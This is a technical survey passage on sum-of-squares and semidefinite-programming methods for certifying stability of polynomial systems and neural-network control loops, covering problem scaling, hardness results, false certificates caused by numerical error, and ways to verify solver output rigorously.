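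For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the list z contains every monomial of degree up to d. The Gram matrix Q therefore has C(n + d, d) = (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. If V has degree four and the dynamics are cubic, −V̇ has degree six, so d is 3.

| State variables | Rows of Q | Distinct entries of Q | Equations to match | Memory for the solver's main matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | 3,570 | 924 | 7 MB |
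| 12 | 455 | 103,740 | 18,564 | 2.8 GB |
| 30 | 5,456 | 14,886,696 | 1,947,792 | 30 TB |

The last column assumes a typical interior-point solver, which at each iteration builds and factors a dense matrix with one row and one column per equation, and eight bytes per entry. Factoring work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so going from 6 to 12 state variables multiplies it by about 8,000, and going from 12 to 30 multiplies it by a further million. Peet and Papachristodoulou state that the computation needed to solve a semidefinite program typically grows as the sixth power of the number of rows of Q, which is consistent with this if the number of equations grows as the square of the number of rows.

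Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, put the practical limit for polynomials of degree four or six at "a handful or a dozen variables" unless the problem has special structure. Olucak and Cunis certified robot arms with 24 state variables, but this barely contradicts the limit because they used quadratic approximations of the dynamics. A degree-four condition in 24 variables needs a Gram matrix with 325 rows, compared with 2,925 at degree six.

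### Ways to shrink the problem

Some reductions lose nothing. The argument that cut the list of monomials for Motzkin's polynomial from ten to four works for any polynomial. Toolboxes automate it with the Newton polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains all the polynomial's exponents. This can also help with bad conditioning, but it does little to shrink a general Lyapunov search. If −V̇ may contain the second and sixth powers of every variable, the reduction removes only the constant monomial, which leaves 454 of the 455 rows for 12 variables.

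Symmetry in the system also reduces the size of the problem without limiting what can be proved. Suppose that reversing the sign of every state variable reverses the sign of every time derivative. If V(x) is a valid Lyapunov function, so is V(x) + V(−x), which has no terms of odd degree, so the search can ignore those terms. For 12 variables, Q then splits into blocks of 376 and 79 rows, and the number of equations falls from 18,564 to 13,820. Larger symmetry groups reduce the size further, but a robot with an uneven load or an asymmetric controller may have no symmetry.

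Sparsity can reduce the problem size far more. In a chain of 30 states where every term involves at most three neighbours, 28 blocks of 20 rows each can replace the single matrix of 5,456 rows. However, V may then contain only terms that respect this grouping, and the smaller test can reject a polynomial that is SOS but does not split into SOS pieces for each group. Sparsity is harder to exploit with a neural network controller, because a fully connected network feeds every state into every control input, so the closed loop usually loses the sparsity of the plant.

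Ahmadi and Majumdar instead replace the condition on Q with a stricter one that takes less computation to impose. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which ensures that it has no negative eigenvalue. A polynomial with a diagonally dominant Gram matrix is called DSOS (diagonally-dominant-sum-of-squares), and a linear program can search for one. The SDSOS condition is looser, requiring only that the matrix be diagonally dominant after some rescaling of its rows and columns. Searching for an SDSOS polynomial requires a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program but much easier than a semidefinite one. An SDSOS polynomial is a sum of squares of polynomials that have at most two monomials each.

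Parrilo's quartic from the previous section, 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴, shows how much stricter DSOS is. Its Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalue for any λ between about 0.77 and 3, but it is diagonally dominant only at λ = 1, which gives

(x² − y²)² + (x² + xy)² + 4y⁴.

If the coefficient of x³y rises from 2 to 2.1, the polynomial is still SOS but no longer DSOS. It is SDSOS for the whole range of λ in this example, but (x + y + z)² is not SDSOS, even though it is a single square. To produce a cross term such as 2xy, a sum of two-term squares needs coefficients of x² and y² that add up to at least 2. The three cross terms in (x + y + z)² therefore require the coefficients of x², y² and z² to total at least 6, but they total only 3. Changing coordinates so that x + y + z is one of the variables removes the problem, so whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of coordinates.

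Multipliers let DSOS certificates prove the nonnegativity of some polynomials they would otherwise miss. Ahmadi and Majumdar multiply Motzkin's polynomial, written with a third variable so that all its terms have the same degree, by (x² + y² + z²)². The product is DSOS, so a linear program proves nonnegativity where a plain SOS test fails. *Control and Verification of High-Dimensional Systems with DSOS and SDSOS Programming* applies the DSOS and SDSOS conditions to control problems. These conditions reduce the computation per entry of Q but not the size of Q, which still has nearly 15 million distinct entries at degree six with 30 variables.

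Another approach enforces the polynomial equation at sample points instead of matching coefficients. To certify a level γ for a fixed V, Parrilo's condition in the previous section adds a term rV̇ with an unknown polynomial r. This term vanishes wherever V̇ = 0, so r is unnecessary if the equation has to hold only on that set. *Sampling Algebraic Varieties for Sum of Squares Programs* (Cifuentes and Parrilo, 2017) developed the general method for sets defined by polynomial equations, and *Sampling Quotient-Ring Sum-of-Squares Programs for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Systems* (Shen and Tedrake, 2020) applied it to regions of attraction. Unlike sampled tests of a controller, these samples can prove the result, because two polynomials of limited degree that agree at enough well-chosen points of the set agree on all of it, just as seven values determine a polynomial of degree six in one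 variable.

Shen's thesis, *Convex Optimization and Machine Learning for Scalable Verification and Control*, reports results for a robot with 32 states, the largest known to its author, and tighter results computed 100 to 1,000 times faster. The method needs V in advance, because V determines which states to sample, so it can enlarge the certified level but not search for a better V. It also needs points where V̇ is zero, which a computer usually finds only approximately.

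### Hardness results that bind every method

Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding whether a cubic system is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always answer correctly in polynomial time. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the coefficients are small (*On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields*, 2011).

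The proof turns a logic puzzle into a dynamical system. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses with three entries each, and the task is to make exactly one entry true in every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial

p(x) = Σ xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² + one squared term per clause

is zero exactly when x solves the puzzle. For the clause "x₁, not x₂, x₄", for example, the squared term is (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₄ − 1)². An extra variable turns p into a polynomial P whose terms all have degree four, and P is positive away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

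The dynamical system ż = −∇P(z) moves downhill on P. If P is positive away from the origin, then P is a Lyapunov function and the system is stable. If P is zero at some other state, that state is a minimum of P, so a trajectory that starts there stays there and never reaches the origin. Deciding stability would therefore solve the puzzle.

Whenever one of these systems is stable, ‖z‖² is a Lyapunov function for it, because its rate of change along trajectories is −8P(z). The candidate is therefore known in advance, and all the difficulty lies in checking it, which training a neural certificate cannot avoid. Ahmadi and Parrilo also infer that, unless P = NP, no fixed degree of SOS certificate can suffice for stable cubic systems of every dimension.

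Several related questions are NP-hard too, including whether a given ball lies inside the region of attraction of a cubic system and whether a stabilising controller exists. Even for ẋ = −x, it is NP-hard to decide whether trajectories can leave a set defined by a polynomial of degree four. Local exponential stability, however, is easy to decide because it depends only on the linear part of the dynamics. The hardness results describe how difficulty grows with the number of variables, so they don't rule out fast answers for a particular drone or robot arm.

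Deciding stability remains NP-hard when the controller is a neural network, even one with a single neuron. If we add a state y with ẏ = −y + u to the system ż = −∇P(z) and use the controller u = ½ReLU(−y), the new state always decays to zero. The closed loop is therefore stable exactly when the original system is, and deciding whether the original system is stable is NP-hard.

No algorithm can decide stability for every neural network. Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a 2001 proof by Vincent Blondel and three colleagues for saturated linear systems, which multiply the state by a matrix at each step and then clip every component to a fixed range. ReLU networks can represent these systems, using two neurons per component for the clipping. For polynomial systems without a network, the question is still open. Vladimir Arnold posed it in the 1970s and conjectured that no algorithm can always decide their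 stability. Liu and Fitzsimmons explain that he would have been wrong if every stable polynomial system were guaranteed to have a polynomial Lyapunov function with a computable bound on its degree, because Alfred Tarski's exact method can check in finite time whether one of any fixed degree exists. Their cubic system shows that there is no such guarantee.

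## Audits of solver output: why computed certificates can be false

The theorems in the previous section assume exact arithmetic, which SDP solvers don't use. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) wrote that numerical sensitivity makes it "very hard to find solutions that fully satisfy the Lyapunov conditions", and gave this as one reason for training neural Lyapunov functions instead of computing polynomial ones.

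The only reference cited for this is a 2009 article by Johan Löfberg, who develops the optimisation toolbox YALMIP. According to *Pre- and post-processing sum-of-squares programs*, the YALMIP web page that accompanies the article, SOS programs often lead to SDPs that are huge and ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the input or the arithmetic cause large errors in the answer. But the article is mainly about remedies, including a way to use a slightly wrong solution to prove that a polynomial is SOS. The article is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence that it is very hard to overcome.

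A solver can fail by reporting that no certificate exists when one does, by stopping without an answer, or by returning a false certificate, which is the only one of these failures that endangers safety.

### What the solver accepts

A Gram matrix Q proves that p is SOS only if p equals zᵀQz exactly, but a solver stops once every coefficient matches to within about 10⁻⁸. The remaining mismatch is called the residual.

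The polynomial p(x) = (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁹ is negative at x = 1. The Gram matrix of (x − 1)², with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), is positive semidefinite, with eigenvalues 0 and 2, and matches every coefficient of p to within 10⁻⁹. A solver can therefore return this matrix and report success.

In effect, the solver certifies some polynomial close to p, and that polynomial may be SOS when p is not. For example, Motzkin's polynomial is nonnegative but not SOS, yet adding tiny multiples of high enough even powers of x and y makes it SOS. A solver that works at a high degree can therefore return a false proof that Motzkin's polynomial is SOS, even though the conclusion that it is nonnegative is true.

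An error of 10⁻⁸ in a coefficient can cause a large error in p. If x is an altitude of 100 metres, such an error in the coefficient of x⁶ changes p by 10,000. Rescaling the variables so that the region of interest lies between −1 and 1 fixes this, but the coefficients of high powers can still be hard to determine accurately, because high powers have similar values on that interval. There, x² and x⁴ differ by up to 0.25, while x¹⁰ and x¹² never differ by more than 0.07, so the effects of large changes in the coefficients can almost cancel out.

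Optimisation makes false certificates more likely because it pushes the solution to the boundary of the feasible set, where a small numerical error can make the claim false. For the system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x², the largest valid level is ρ = 1. If the solver returns ρ = 1 + 10⁻⁹ with the multiplier 2x², the polynomial that should be a sum of squares is −2 × 10⁻⁹x², and its coefficient is within the solver's tolerance of zero. But the set V ≤ ρ contains x = 1 in its interior, and a system that starts there stays there and never returns to the origin. This particular error is too small to matter in practice, since engineers don't know the dynamics of a real machine to nine digits.

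The YALMIP page *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions* lets users decide whether to accept a slightly infeasible answer when the solver finishes and reports no problems. Accepting it is reasonable for exploratory work, but the result isn't a proof.

Roux thinks that the solver stopping early probably matters much more than rounding. Higher numerical precision would not remove the problem, because the same interior-point method run in exact rational arithmetic would be far slower and would still stop short of an exact solution.

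### Published invariants that are false

The clearest published cases of false certificates come from program verification, where the mathematics is almost the same as in discrete-time control. An inductive invariant of a program loop is a set of states that includes every permitted starting state and that the program cannot leave by running the loop. Similarly, a closed-loop system that starts in a certified sublevel set of a Lyapunov function stays in it.

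Roux gives an example with two variables, which start within 1.5 of the origin. Each pass replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then replaces x₂ with −x₁. Numerical optimisation produced the "invariant" p ≥ 0, where

p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

A pocket calculator is enough to refute this claim. The state (2, 1) is in the set, since p is about 3.5 there, but the next state, (2, −2), is outside it, with p about −18.7. The program can also leave the set from a permitted start. From (1.06, 1.06), three passes lead to about (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4, and the variables then grow without limit. Martin-Dorel and Roux use this example in a talk to show that optimisation can produce wrong results without warning.

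Their other example is from a paper that Assalé Adjé, Pierre-Loïc Garoche and Victor Magron published in 2015. The program starts with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.2, and each pass computes

- (x₁² + x₂³, x₁³ + x₂²) if x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1;
- (0.5x₁³ + 0.4x₂², −0.6x₁² + 0.3x₂²) otherwise.

The published invariant is a polynomial of degree six with 28 coefficients. At (2, −1) its value is about 0.73, so the state is in the claimed set. The next state is (4.4, −2.1), where the value is about −49, so it is outside the set. Roux plots several such violations. He also proved a different invariant of degree eight for this program by rigorously checking the solver's output.

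These violations are all far larger than the solver's tolerance, so an engineer could not dismiss them as rounding. The two examples show that false certificates get published, but not how often. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017) examined the common failures in this kind of work more systematically in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, and listed floating-point errors, ill-conditioning, failure of strict feasibility and the details of the solver's algorithm as causes. They also tried existing tools for guaranteed semidefinite programming and found that these often fell short of what the search for invariants requires.

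### Why the equilibrium causes trouble

A problem is strictly feasible if it has a solution whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Small changes to the entries of such a solution don't make an eigenvalue negative. Without strict feasibility, every valid Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue, so a tiny error can make the matrix invalid.

One common cause is a state where p is zero. Suppose p(x₀) = 0, and let v = z(x₀) be the vector of monomials evaluated at that state. Then vᵀQv = 0 for every valid Gram matrix Q. Since Q factors as LᵀL, vᵀQv is the squared length of Lv, so Lv = 0 and therefore Qv = 0. Unless v itself is zero, this means that no valid Gram matrix is positive definite.

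In Lyapunov conditions, V and V̇ are always zero at the equilibrium by definition. If z includes the constant monomial 1, then z(0) = (1, 0, …, 0), and the first row and column of every valid Gram matrix must be zero, so the matrix cannot be positive definite. Leaving the constant out of z, which the Newton polytope reduction does automatically, removes this obstacle because z(0) is then zero. This barely shrinks a general Lyapunov search, but it can make the problem strictly feasible.

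The monomials for the multiplier σ must also exclude the constant. At the equilibrium, −V̇ − σ(ρ − V) equals −ρσ(0), which can't be negative if the expression is SOS, so σ(0) must be zero.

Zeros also appear at an optimum. YALMIP's page on strictly feasible solutions uses the polynomial

p(x, y) = (1 + xy)² − xy + (1 − y)²

and looks for its greatest lower bound on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The answer is ¾, because

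p − ¾ = (xy + ½)² + (1 − y)²,

which is zero at x = −½, y = 1. With z = (1, y, xy), this polynomial has only one Gram matrix, with rows (5/4, −1, ½), (−1, 1, 0) and (½, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 9/4, and its kernel contains (1, 1, −½), the value of z at the minimum. Maximising the level ρ of a Lyapunov function has the same effect if the level rises until V̇ reaches zero somewhere on the rim.

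### Solvers that stop without an answer

Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, gives tiny problems that defeat two established solvers, SDPA and DSDP. One has a 4×4 matrix with two unknowns, a and b. The difficulty comes from a 2×2 block with rows

(7 + b, a − 5), (a − 5, −7 − b).

A matrix with no negative eigenvalue has no negative diagonal entry. The two diagonal entries here add up to zero, so both must be zero and b is −7. A zero on the diagonal also forces the rest of its row to be zero, so a is 5. The rest of the matrix is valid for these values, so the problem has exactly one solution. Neither solver found even an approximate solution.

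His other main example starts from the fact that y² ≥ 2 and y⁴ ≤ 1 can't both hold. A short identity proves this:

(⅔ + ⅓y²)(y² − 2) + ⅓(1 − y⁴) = −1.

If both inequalities held, the left side could not be negative. Monniaux replaced y with 3a + b + 1 and used the solvers to search for such an identity, with an extra SOS term built from the monomials 1, a, b and ab. The claim is still true, but both solvers failed with a message that their steps had become too small.

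The cause is the monomial ab. Along the line 3a + b = 0, nothing else in the identity can cancel a positive multiple of (ab)², so the diagonal entry for ab must be zero, and so must the rest of its row. Matching coefficients leaves three numbers α₁, α₂ and α₃ free, and every valid choice satisfies α₂ = 9α₁ − 10, so the solutions lie on a plane. A solver gets closer to this plane with higher precision but will almost never land exactly on it. When Monniaux substituted the equation of the plane into the problem by hand, numerical solving worked.

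Monniaux concluded that finding such proofs through numerical semidefinite programming is impractical, but this seems too pessimistic for Lyapunov functions. His problems require an exact identity whose right side is −1, and the structure of the inequalities can leave no slack. A Lyapunov condition is a strict inequality away from the equilibrium. Once the constant monomial is removed, there is often some slack, and the user can create more by accepting a slightly smaller region.

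### Turning an approximate answer into a proof

A solver's answer can still lead to a rigorous proof, even though its coefficients don't match exactly. Martin-Dorel and Roux describe a check with three steps, for a Gram matrix with s rows:

1. Confirm that every monomial of p is a product of two entries of z.
2. Compute a number δ that is at least as large as every difference between a coefficient of p and the same coefficient of zᵀQz.
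3. Confirm that Q − sδI has no negative eigenvalue, where I is the identity matrix.

If all three steps succeed, p is SOS. To see why, take each coefficient's mismatch and share it equally among the entries of Q that contribute to that coefficient. This gives a matrix E whose entries are at most δ in size, and p = zᵀ(Q + E)z exactly. For any vector v of length 1,

|vᵀEv| ≤ δ(|v₁| + … + |vₛ|)² ≤ sδ,

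so adding E lowers no eigenvalue by more than sδ. If every eigenvalue of Q is at least sδ, then Q + E has no negative eigenvalue and is a valid Gram matrix for p. The check never needs to compute Q + E itself.

The user has to recompute δ in interval or rational arithmetic because the solver's reported value contains rounding errors. Step 3 uses a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as RᵀR with R triangular and fails if it requires the square root of a negative number. Rounding could let it succeed on a matrix that has a slightly negative eigenvalue. A theorem by Siegfried Rump rules this out if the user first subtracts a further small number c from the diagonal. With s = 1,000, δ = 10⁻⁸ and entries of size around 1, c is at most 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible compared with the allowance for the residual, sδ = 10⁻⁵.

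The following table shows the results of the check for Parrilo's quartic and the other small examples above. The quartic has a valid Gram matrix for each λ between about 0.77 and 3. The assumed value of δ is 10⁻⁸ in every row except the third, where it is 10⁻⁹.

| Polynomial | Smallest eigenvalue of Q | Margin needed, sδ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrilo's quartic, λ = 3 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | fails, although the polynomial is SOS |
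| Parrilo's quartic, λ = 2 | 0.65 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | passes |
| (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | fails, as it should |
| p − ¾ (YALMIP's example) | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | fails, although the polynomial is SOS |
| p − 0.7499925 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | passes |

With λ = 2, the quartic would still pass if the coefficients were off by as much as 0.2. With λ = 3, it would fail even if δ were zero, because of the allowance c. The check is sound but incomplete, since it never accepts a polynomial that isn't SOS but rejects some that are.

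Auditing a certificate takes very little computing time compared with searching for one. For a degree-six polynomial in 12 state variables, the audit's Cholesky decomposition factors a matrix with 455 rows. A typical interior-point solver factors one with 18,564 rows at every iteration, which takes roughly 70,000 times as much work.

### Leaving room for the check

Roux points out that solver output often fails this check at first because the smallest eigenvalue of Q is too close to zero. His remedy, padding, is to ask the solver from the beginning for a matrix that satisfies Q − sδI ⪰ 0, where ⪰ 0 means "has no negative eigenvalue". The user can choose δ before running the solver, based on the preset tolerance that the residual must fall below for the solver to stop. Padding adds no unknowns to the problem, and it excludes only certificates with a margin below sδ, which the check would have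 rejected anyway.

For problems with an objective, YALMIP's page recommends solving twice. The user first finds the optimum, then drops the objective and asks for any solution whose value is slightly worse. Optimizing tends to push the solution to the edge of the allowed set, whereas without an objective the solver tends to return one near the middle. In the table, lowering the bound from ¾ to 0.7499925, a change of 0.001%, raises the smallest eigenvalue from zero to about a hundred times the margin needed.

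The same approach works for a region of attraction. In the example ẋ = −x + x³, the user can choose ρ = 0.99 and the multiplier 2.01x². The expression that must be SOS is then 0.0101x² + 0.01x⁴, and the smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix is 0.01. This proves that the region of attraction contains |x| < √0.99 ≈ 0.995, which is almost all of the true region |x| < 1.

Facial reduction instead removes the directions in which Q has to be singular. Every valid Gram matrix for p − ¾ has (1, 1, −½) in its kernel, so the three monomials 1, y and xy can be replaced without loss by two combinations that vanish at the minimum, 1 − y and xy + ½. In this basis, the Gram matrix is the 2×2 identity matrix, which passes the check easily and proves the exact bound ¾. Dropping the constant monomial from a Lyapunov search is the simplest case of facial reduction.

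This was easy because the minimum was known exactly. In general, finding the right directions means solving further SDPs, which may be as hard as the original one. Faster versions solve linear programs or scan the constraints for simple patterns, such as a diagonal entry that must be zero. They miss some cases, and a change of coordinates can hide a pattern that was easy to spot. Monniaux similarly objects that computing the smallest affine subspace containing all the solutions is at least as hard as finding one solution.

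Löfberg's post-processing makes an educated guess instead. YALMIP solves the problem once, treats very small entries of Q as zeros, removes whatever this makes unnecessary and solves again. A wrong guess can make the second search fail, but it can't make a false proof valid, because a Gram matrix for fewer monomials has to meet the same conditions. His first example is

12 + y² − 2x³y + 2yz² + x⁶ − 2x³z² + z⁴ + x²y².

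The search starts with 15 monomials. The Newton polytope reduction leaves 9, a symmetry splits these into blocks of 2 and 7, and post-processing leaves 5. The final matrix has integer entries, and one can read the proof directly from it: the polynomial is 12 + (x³ − y − z²)² + (xy)².

The larger example is a polynomial in four variables that starts with 365 monomials. The Newton polytope reduction leaves 137, and symmetries split these into 16 blocks, the largest with 17 rows. Together, these steps reduce the number of distinct matrix entries from 66,795 to 715. Post-processing removes another 31 monomials, and the residual then drops by several orders of magnitude. This is a single example that Löfberg chose to demonstrate his own toolbox, but it shows that the size of the residual can depend heavily on how the user sets up the problem.

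The criticism by Chang and colleagues therefore applies well to raw solver output, but less well to output that someone has padded and checked. Their own method excludes a small ball around the equilibrium to avoid numerical problems. In two of their four examples, they also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the logic solver that checked them.

### Exact certificates

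Some claims leave no margin for numerical error. The polynomial (x − ⅔y)² has only one Gram matrix, which is singular, so neither padding nor a better solver can help. Proving such a claim requires an exact solution.

Peyrl and Parrilo (2008), in *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, round the entries of the numerical solution Q to fractions, adjust them so that all coefficients match exactly, and then confirm in exact arithmetic that no eigenvalue is negative. For Parrilo's quartic, which requires 2q₁₂ + q₃₃ = −1, a solver might return q₁₂ = −1.99999998 and q₃₃ = 3.00000001. Rounding gives −2 and 3, which satisfy the equation exactly.

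If the problem is strictly feasible, rounding finely enough always works, because a small enough change to a strictly feasible solution leaves the matrix positive semidefinite. If the problem is feasible but not strictly feasible, rounding can fail. For example, rounding the Gram matrix of (x − ⅔y)² to eight decimals gives the rows (1, −0.66666667) and (−0.66666667, 0.44444444). The determinant is about −9 × 10⁻⁹, so the rounded polynomial is negative at some states. Rounding to simple fractions would work here, but the right fractions are rarely obvious in a large problem.

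In *Sums of squares in Macaulay2*, Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo (2020) made rational rounding available in a computer algebra system. The main drawback of rounding is the computation needed afterwards to verify the result. Exact arithmetic with fractions can produce enormous numerators and denominators, and Martin-Dorel and Roux warn that verification can then require dramatically more computation.

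Solving the whole SDP exactly takes even more computation. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) reports that exact and arbitrary-precision solvers did not scale to its benchmarks. The researchers instead rounded numerical results to five decimal places, which they found fairly accurate, although some of their programs needed coefficients such as 5/12, which floating-point numbers cannot represent exactly. In *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019), the numerical solver proposes an invariant and a symbolic tool checks it. This is sound, but the symbolic check can become very slow as the number of variables grows.

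For problems that are not strictly feasible, Monniaux and Corbineau developed a better form of rounding. It uses the LLL algorithm, which finds relations with small integer coefficients among approximate numbers. In Monniaux's example above, the relation to recover would be 9α₁ − α₂ = 10. The solver can then search within the plane defined by this relation, where the problem is strictly feasible.

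Rounding is hopeless if no rational solution exists. Consider the two matrices with rows

(1, t), (t, 2) and (2t, 2), (2, t).

The first matrix has no negative eigenvalue only if t² ≤ 2, and the second only if t ≥ 0 and t² ≥ 2. So t must be √2, and no rational solution exists. A hybrid method can handle such cases by using the approximate solution to construct a system of polynomial equations with an isolated real solution nearby, then proving by exact algebra that this solution exists. It doesn't need strict feasibility or a rational solution, but it requires solving polynomial systems exactly, which is practical only for small problems.

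### Proving that no certificate exists

A solver can also be wrong when it reports that a problem is infeasible. A dual certificate can prove infeasibility. It is a linear function L that assigns a number to each polynomial. If L is nonnegative on every square that could appear in the decomposition but negative on p, then p can't be a sum of such squares.

Motzkin's polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 has a simple one. As the previous section showed, only the monomials 1, xy, x²y and xy² could appear in the squares. Let L assign 1 to the monomials 1, x⁴y² and x²y⁴, assign 2 to x²y², and assign 0 to all others. Then

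L((a + b·xy + c·x²y + d·xy²)²) = a² + 2b² + c² + d²,

which is never negative, while L(M) = 1 + 1 − 6 + 1 = −3. So M is not SOS. The certificate also has plenty of slack, so small errors in the numbers would not spoil it.

Many solvers compute the dual solution along with the primal one, and a user can check it for rounding errors much as they would check a Gram matrix. If it passes, a better solver would not help, and the search needs a higher degree or different monomials. Passing this check doesn't show that p is negative anywhere or that the closed loop is unstable. In degenerate problems, there may be no valid Gram matrix and no dual certificate with any slack, and then the numerical solver can't settle the question.

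### Checking the proof in Rocq

Even a rigorous check can be wrong if the program that runs it has a bug. Martin-Dorel and Roux therefore built ValidSDP, a library for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. A proof assistant accepts a theorem only if a small core program can verify every logical step. ValidSDP gets Q from an ordinary SDP solver and then runs the validity check inside Rocq, so the proof fails if the solver returns a wrong matrix.

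They also had to prove in Rocq that the check is correct, including the bound on rounding errors in the Cholesky decomposition. That part takes six pages on paper and 5,100 lines of code in the proof assistant. Users don't have to repeat this work. In one of Roux's examples, a single command takes 0.46 seconds to prove that a polynomial in three variables, more than 80 lines long, is never negative.

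Earlier proof-assistant tools mostly used exact fractions. John Harrison's 2007 procedure for the proof assistant HOL Light, for example, rounds the solver's answer to fractions of moderate size. Such tools can prove inequalities with no slack when they find the right fractions. ValidSDP is meant for larger problems, where fractions would be too slow, but it usually needs some slack.

Rocq verifies a theorem about the polynomial the user enters. Someone still has to show that this polynomial describes the closed loop, which takes additional work if the controller is a neural network.

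## Semidefinite programs applied to loops that contain a neural network

A network of ReLU or tanh neurons isn't a polynomial, so the search for a Lyapunov function V treats each neuron's output as an extra variable, tied to the neuron's input by polynomial equations or inequalities. V then has to fall for every combination of values that satisfies these constraints. A stable closed loop may fail this test if the constraints also allow outputs that the network never produces. Constraints that describe the network exactly avoid this source of failure.

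### Bounding each neuron

Write v for a neuron's input and y for its output, both measured from their values at the equilibrium. A sector bound confines y to the region between two lines with slopes α and β:

(y − αv)(βv − y) ≥ 0.

For a ReLU that switches at the equilibrium, the slopes are 0 and 1, so the output y can be anything between 0 and the input v. For tanh, the bound depends on how large v can get. tanh(v) lies between 0.33v and v if |v| is at most 3, and between 0.92v and v if |v| is at most 0.5. Tools therefore start by bounding every neuron's input over the region of interest. A slope bound limits the difference between two neurons' outputs in the same way, but a network with 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs.

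Control engineers call these bounds quadratic constraints. The standard stability test based on them is a theorem by Yin, Seiler and Arcak, which Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, restate for a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state. The test looks for V = xᵀPx and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

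V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − yᵢ) < 0

whenever the states and neuron outputs are not all zero. The sum is never negative for outputs the network can produce, so V must fall. Every term is quadratic, so the whole condition is a single matrix inequality with one row per state and one per neuron. With 2 states and 64 neurons, that makes 66 rows and 67 unknowns. A second condition keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the region where the bounds on the neurons hold, and the ellipsoid is then part of the region of attraction.

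Zhang and Xu extend the test to plants whose matrix entries are known only to lie in intervals. Checking every combination of interval endpoints is enough, but these can number 2^(n(n+m)) for n states and m inputs. That is 64 for two states and one input, and about 280 trillion for six states and two inputs. Zhang and Xu therefore derive stricter conditions that cover all the combinations at once. For the two-state loop with 64 neurons, one version uses a matrix with 70 rows and another uses one with 68.

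Reach-SDP, a 2020 method by Hu, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, uses quadratic constraints to enclose reachable sets instead of searching for a Lyapunov function.

Sector bounds can be too loose to prove that even a very simple loop is stable. For example, the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u is unstable without control, but the controller u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stabilizes it. This controller simplifies to u = −x, so the closed loop halves the state at each step. But the sector bounds also allow both neurons to output zero, in which case x⁺ = 1.5x and the state grows. No Lyapunov function of any degree can decrease along that trajectory, so the proof fails. Adding a slope bound on the pair of neurons doesn't help, because it also allows both outputs to be zero.

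### Describing each neuron exactly

Three polynomial constraints describe a ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y(y − v) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or v, and the inequalities make y the larger of the two. This description is semialgebraic, meaning it uses only polynomial equations and inequalities. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) used it to search for Lyapunov functions with SOS programming. Each inequality gets an SOS multiplier, as in the region-of-attraction problems above, and each equation gets a multiplier that can be any polynomial.

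With y₁ and y₂ as the outputs of the two neurons in the example, the exact description gives a short proof. For V = x², the two equations imply

V(x) − V(x⁺) = ¾x² + 2(y₁ − x)(y₂ + x).

Both factors in the last term are nonnegative, so V decreases. The proof requires multiplying two of the inequalities. Korda's conditions use each inequality separately. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) also allows products, which makes the semidefinite program larger.

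The certificate V can be a polynomial in the neuron outputs as well as the state. For a ReLU controller, V is then a piecewise polynomial in the state, with pieces that meet where neurons switch. This form suits the controller better than a single polynomial.

Exactness doesn't guarantee success. Because stability is undecidable even for linear plants with ReLU controllers, Korda infers that no formula can determine how high a degree is enough. He also proved that if the closed loop has a twice-differentiable Lyapunov function that is at least ‖x‖² and falls by at least ‖x‖² at each step, then a polynomial one exists on any bounded region. He could not show that exponential stability alone implies this.

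### How large the problem becomes

In discrete time, the decrease condition compares V at two consecutive states. If V depends on the neuron outputs, the condition contains the network twice. For a loop with 2 states, 64 neurons and 1 input, the condition therefore has 2 × (2 + 64 + 1) = 134 variables.

| Test | Rows of the main matrix |
|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 66 |
| Exact description, degree 2 | 135 |
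| Exact description, degree 4 | 9,180 |

At degree four, the Gram matrix has about 42 million distinct entries, and 14.5 million coefficients must match. A typical interior-point solver would need about 1.7 petabytes to store its main matrix. This two-state loop gives a larger problem than the 30-state, degree-six polynomial system in the earlier table, whose Gram matrix had 5,456 rows.

The count falls if V depends only on the state and time is continuous, because the network then appears only once. Substituting the formula for u leaves 66 variables, and a degree-four condition needs a matrix with 2,278 rows. That is still far too many for a general-purpose solver, so users keep the degree at two, keep the network small or use only some of the monomials.

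### Early experiments

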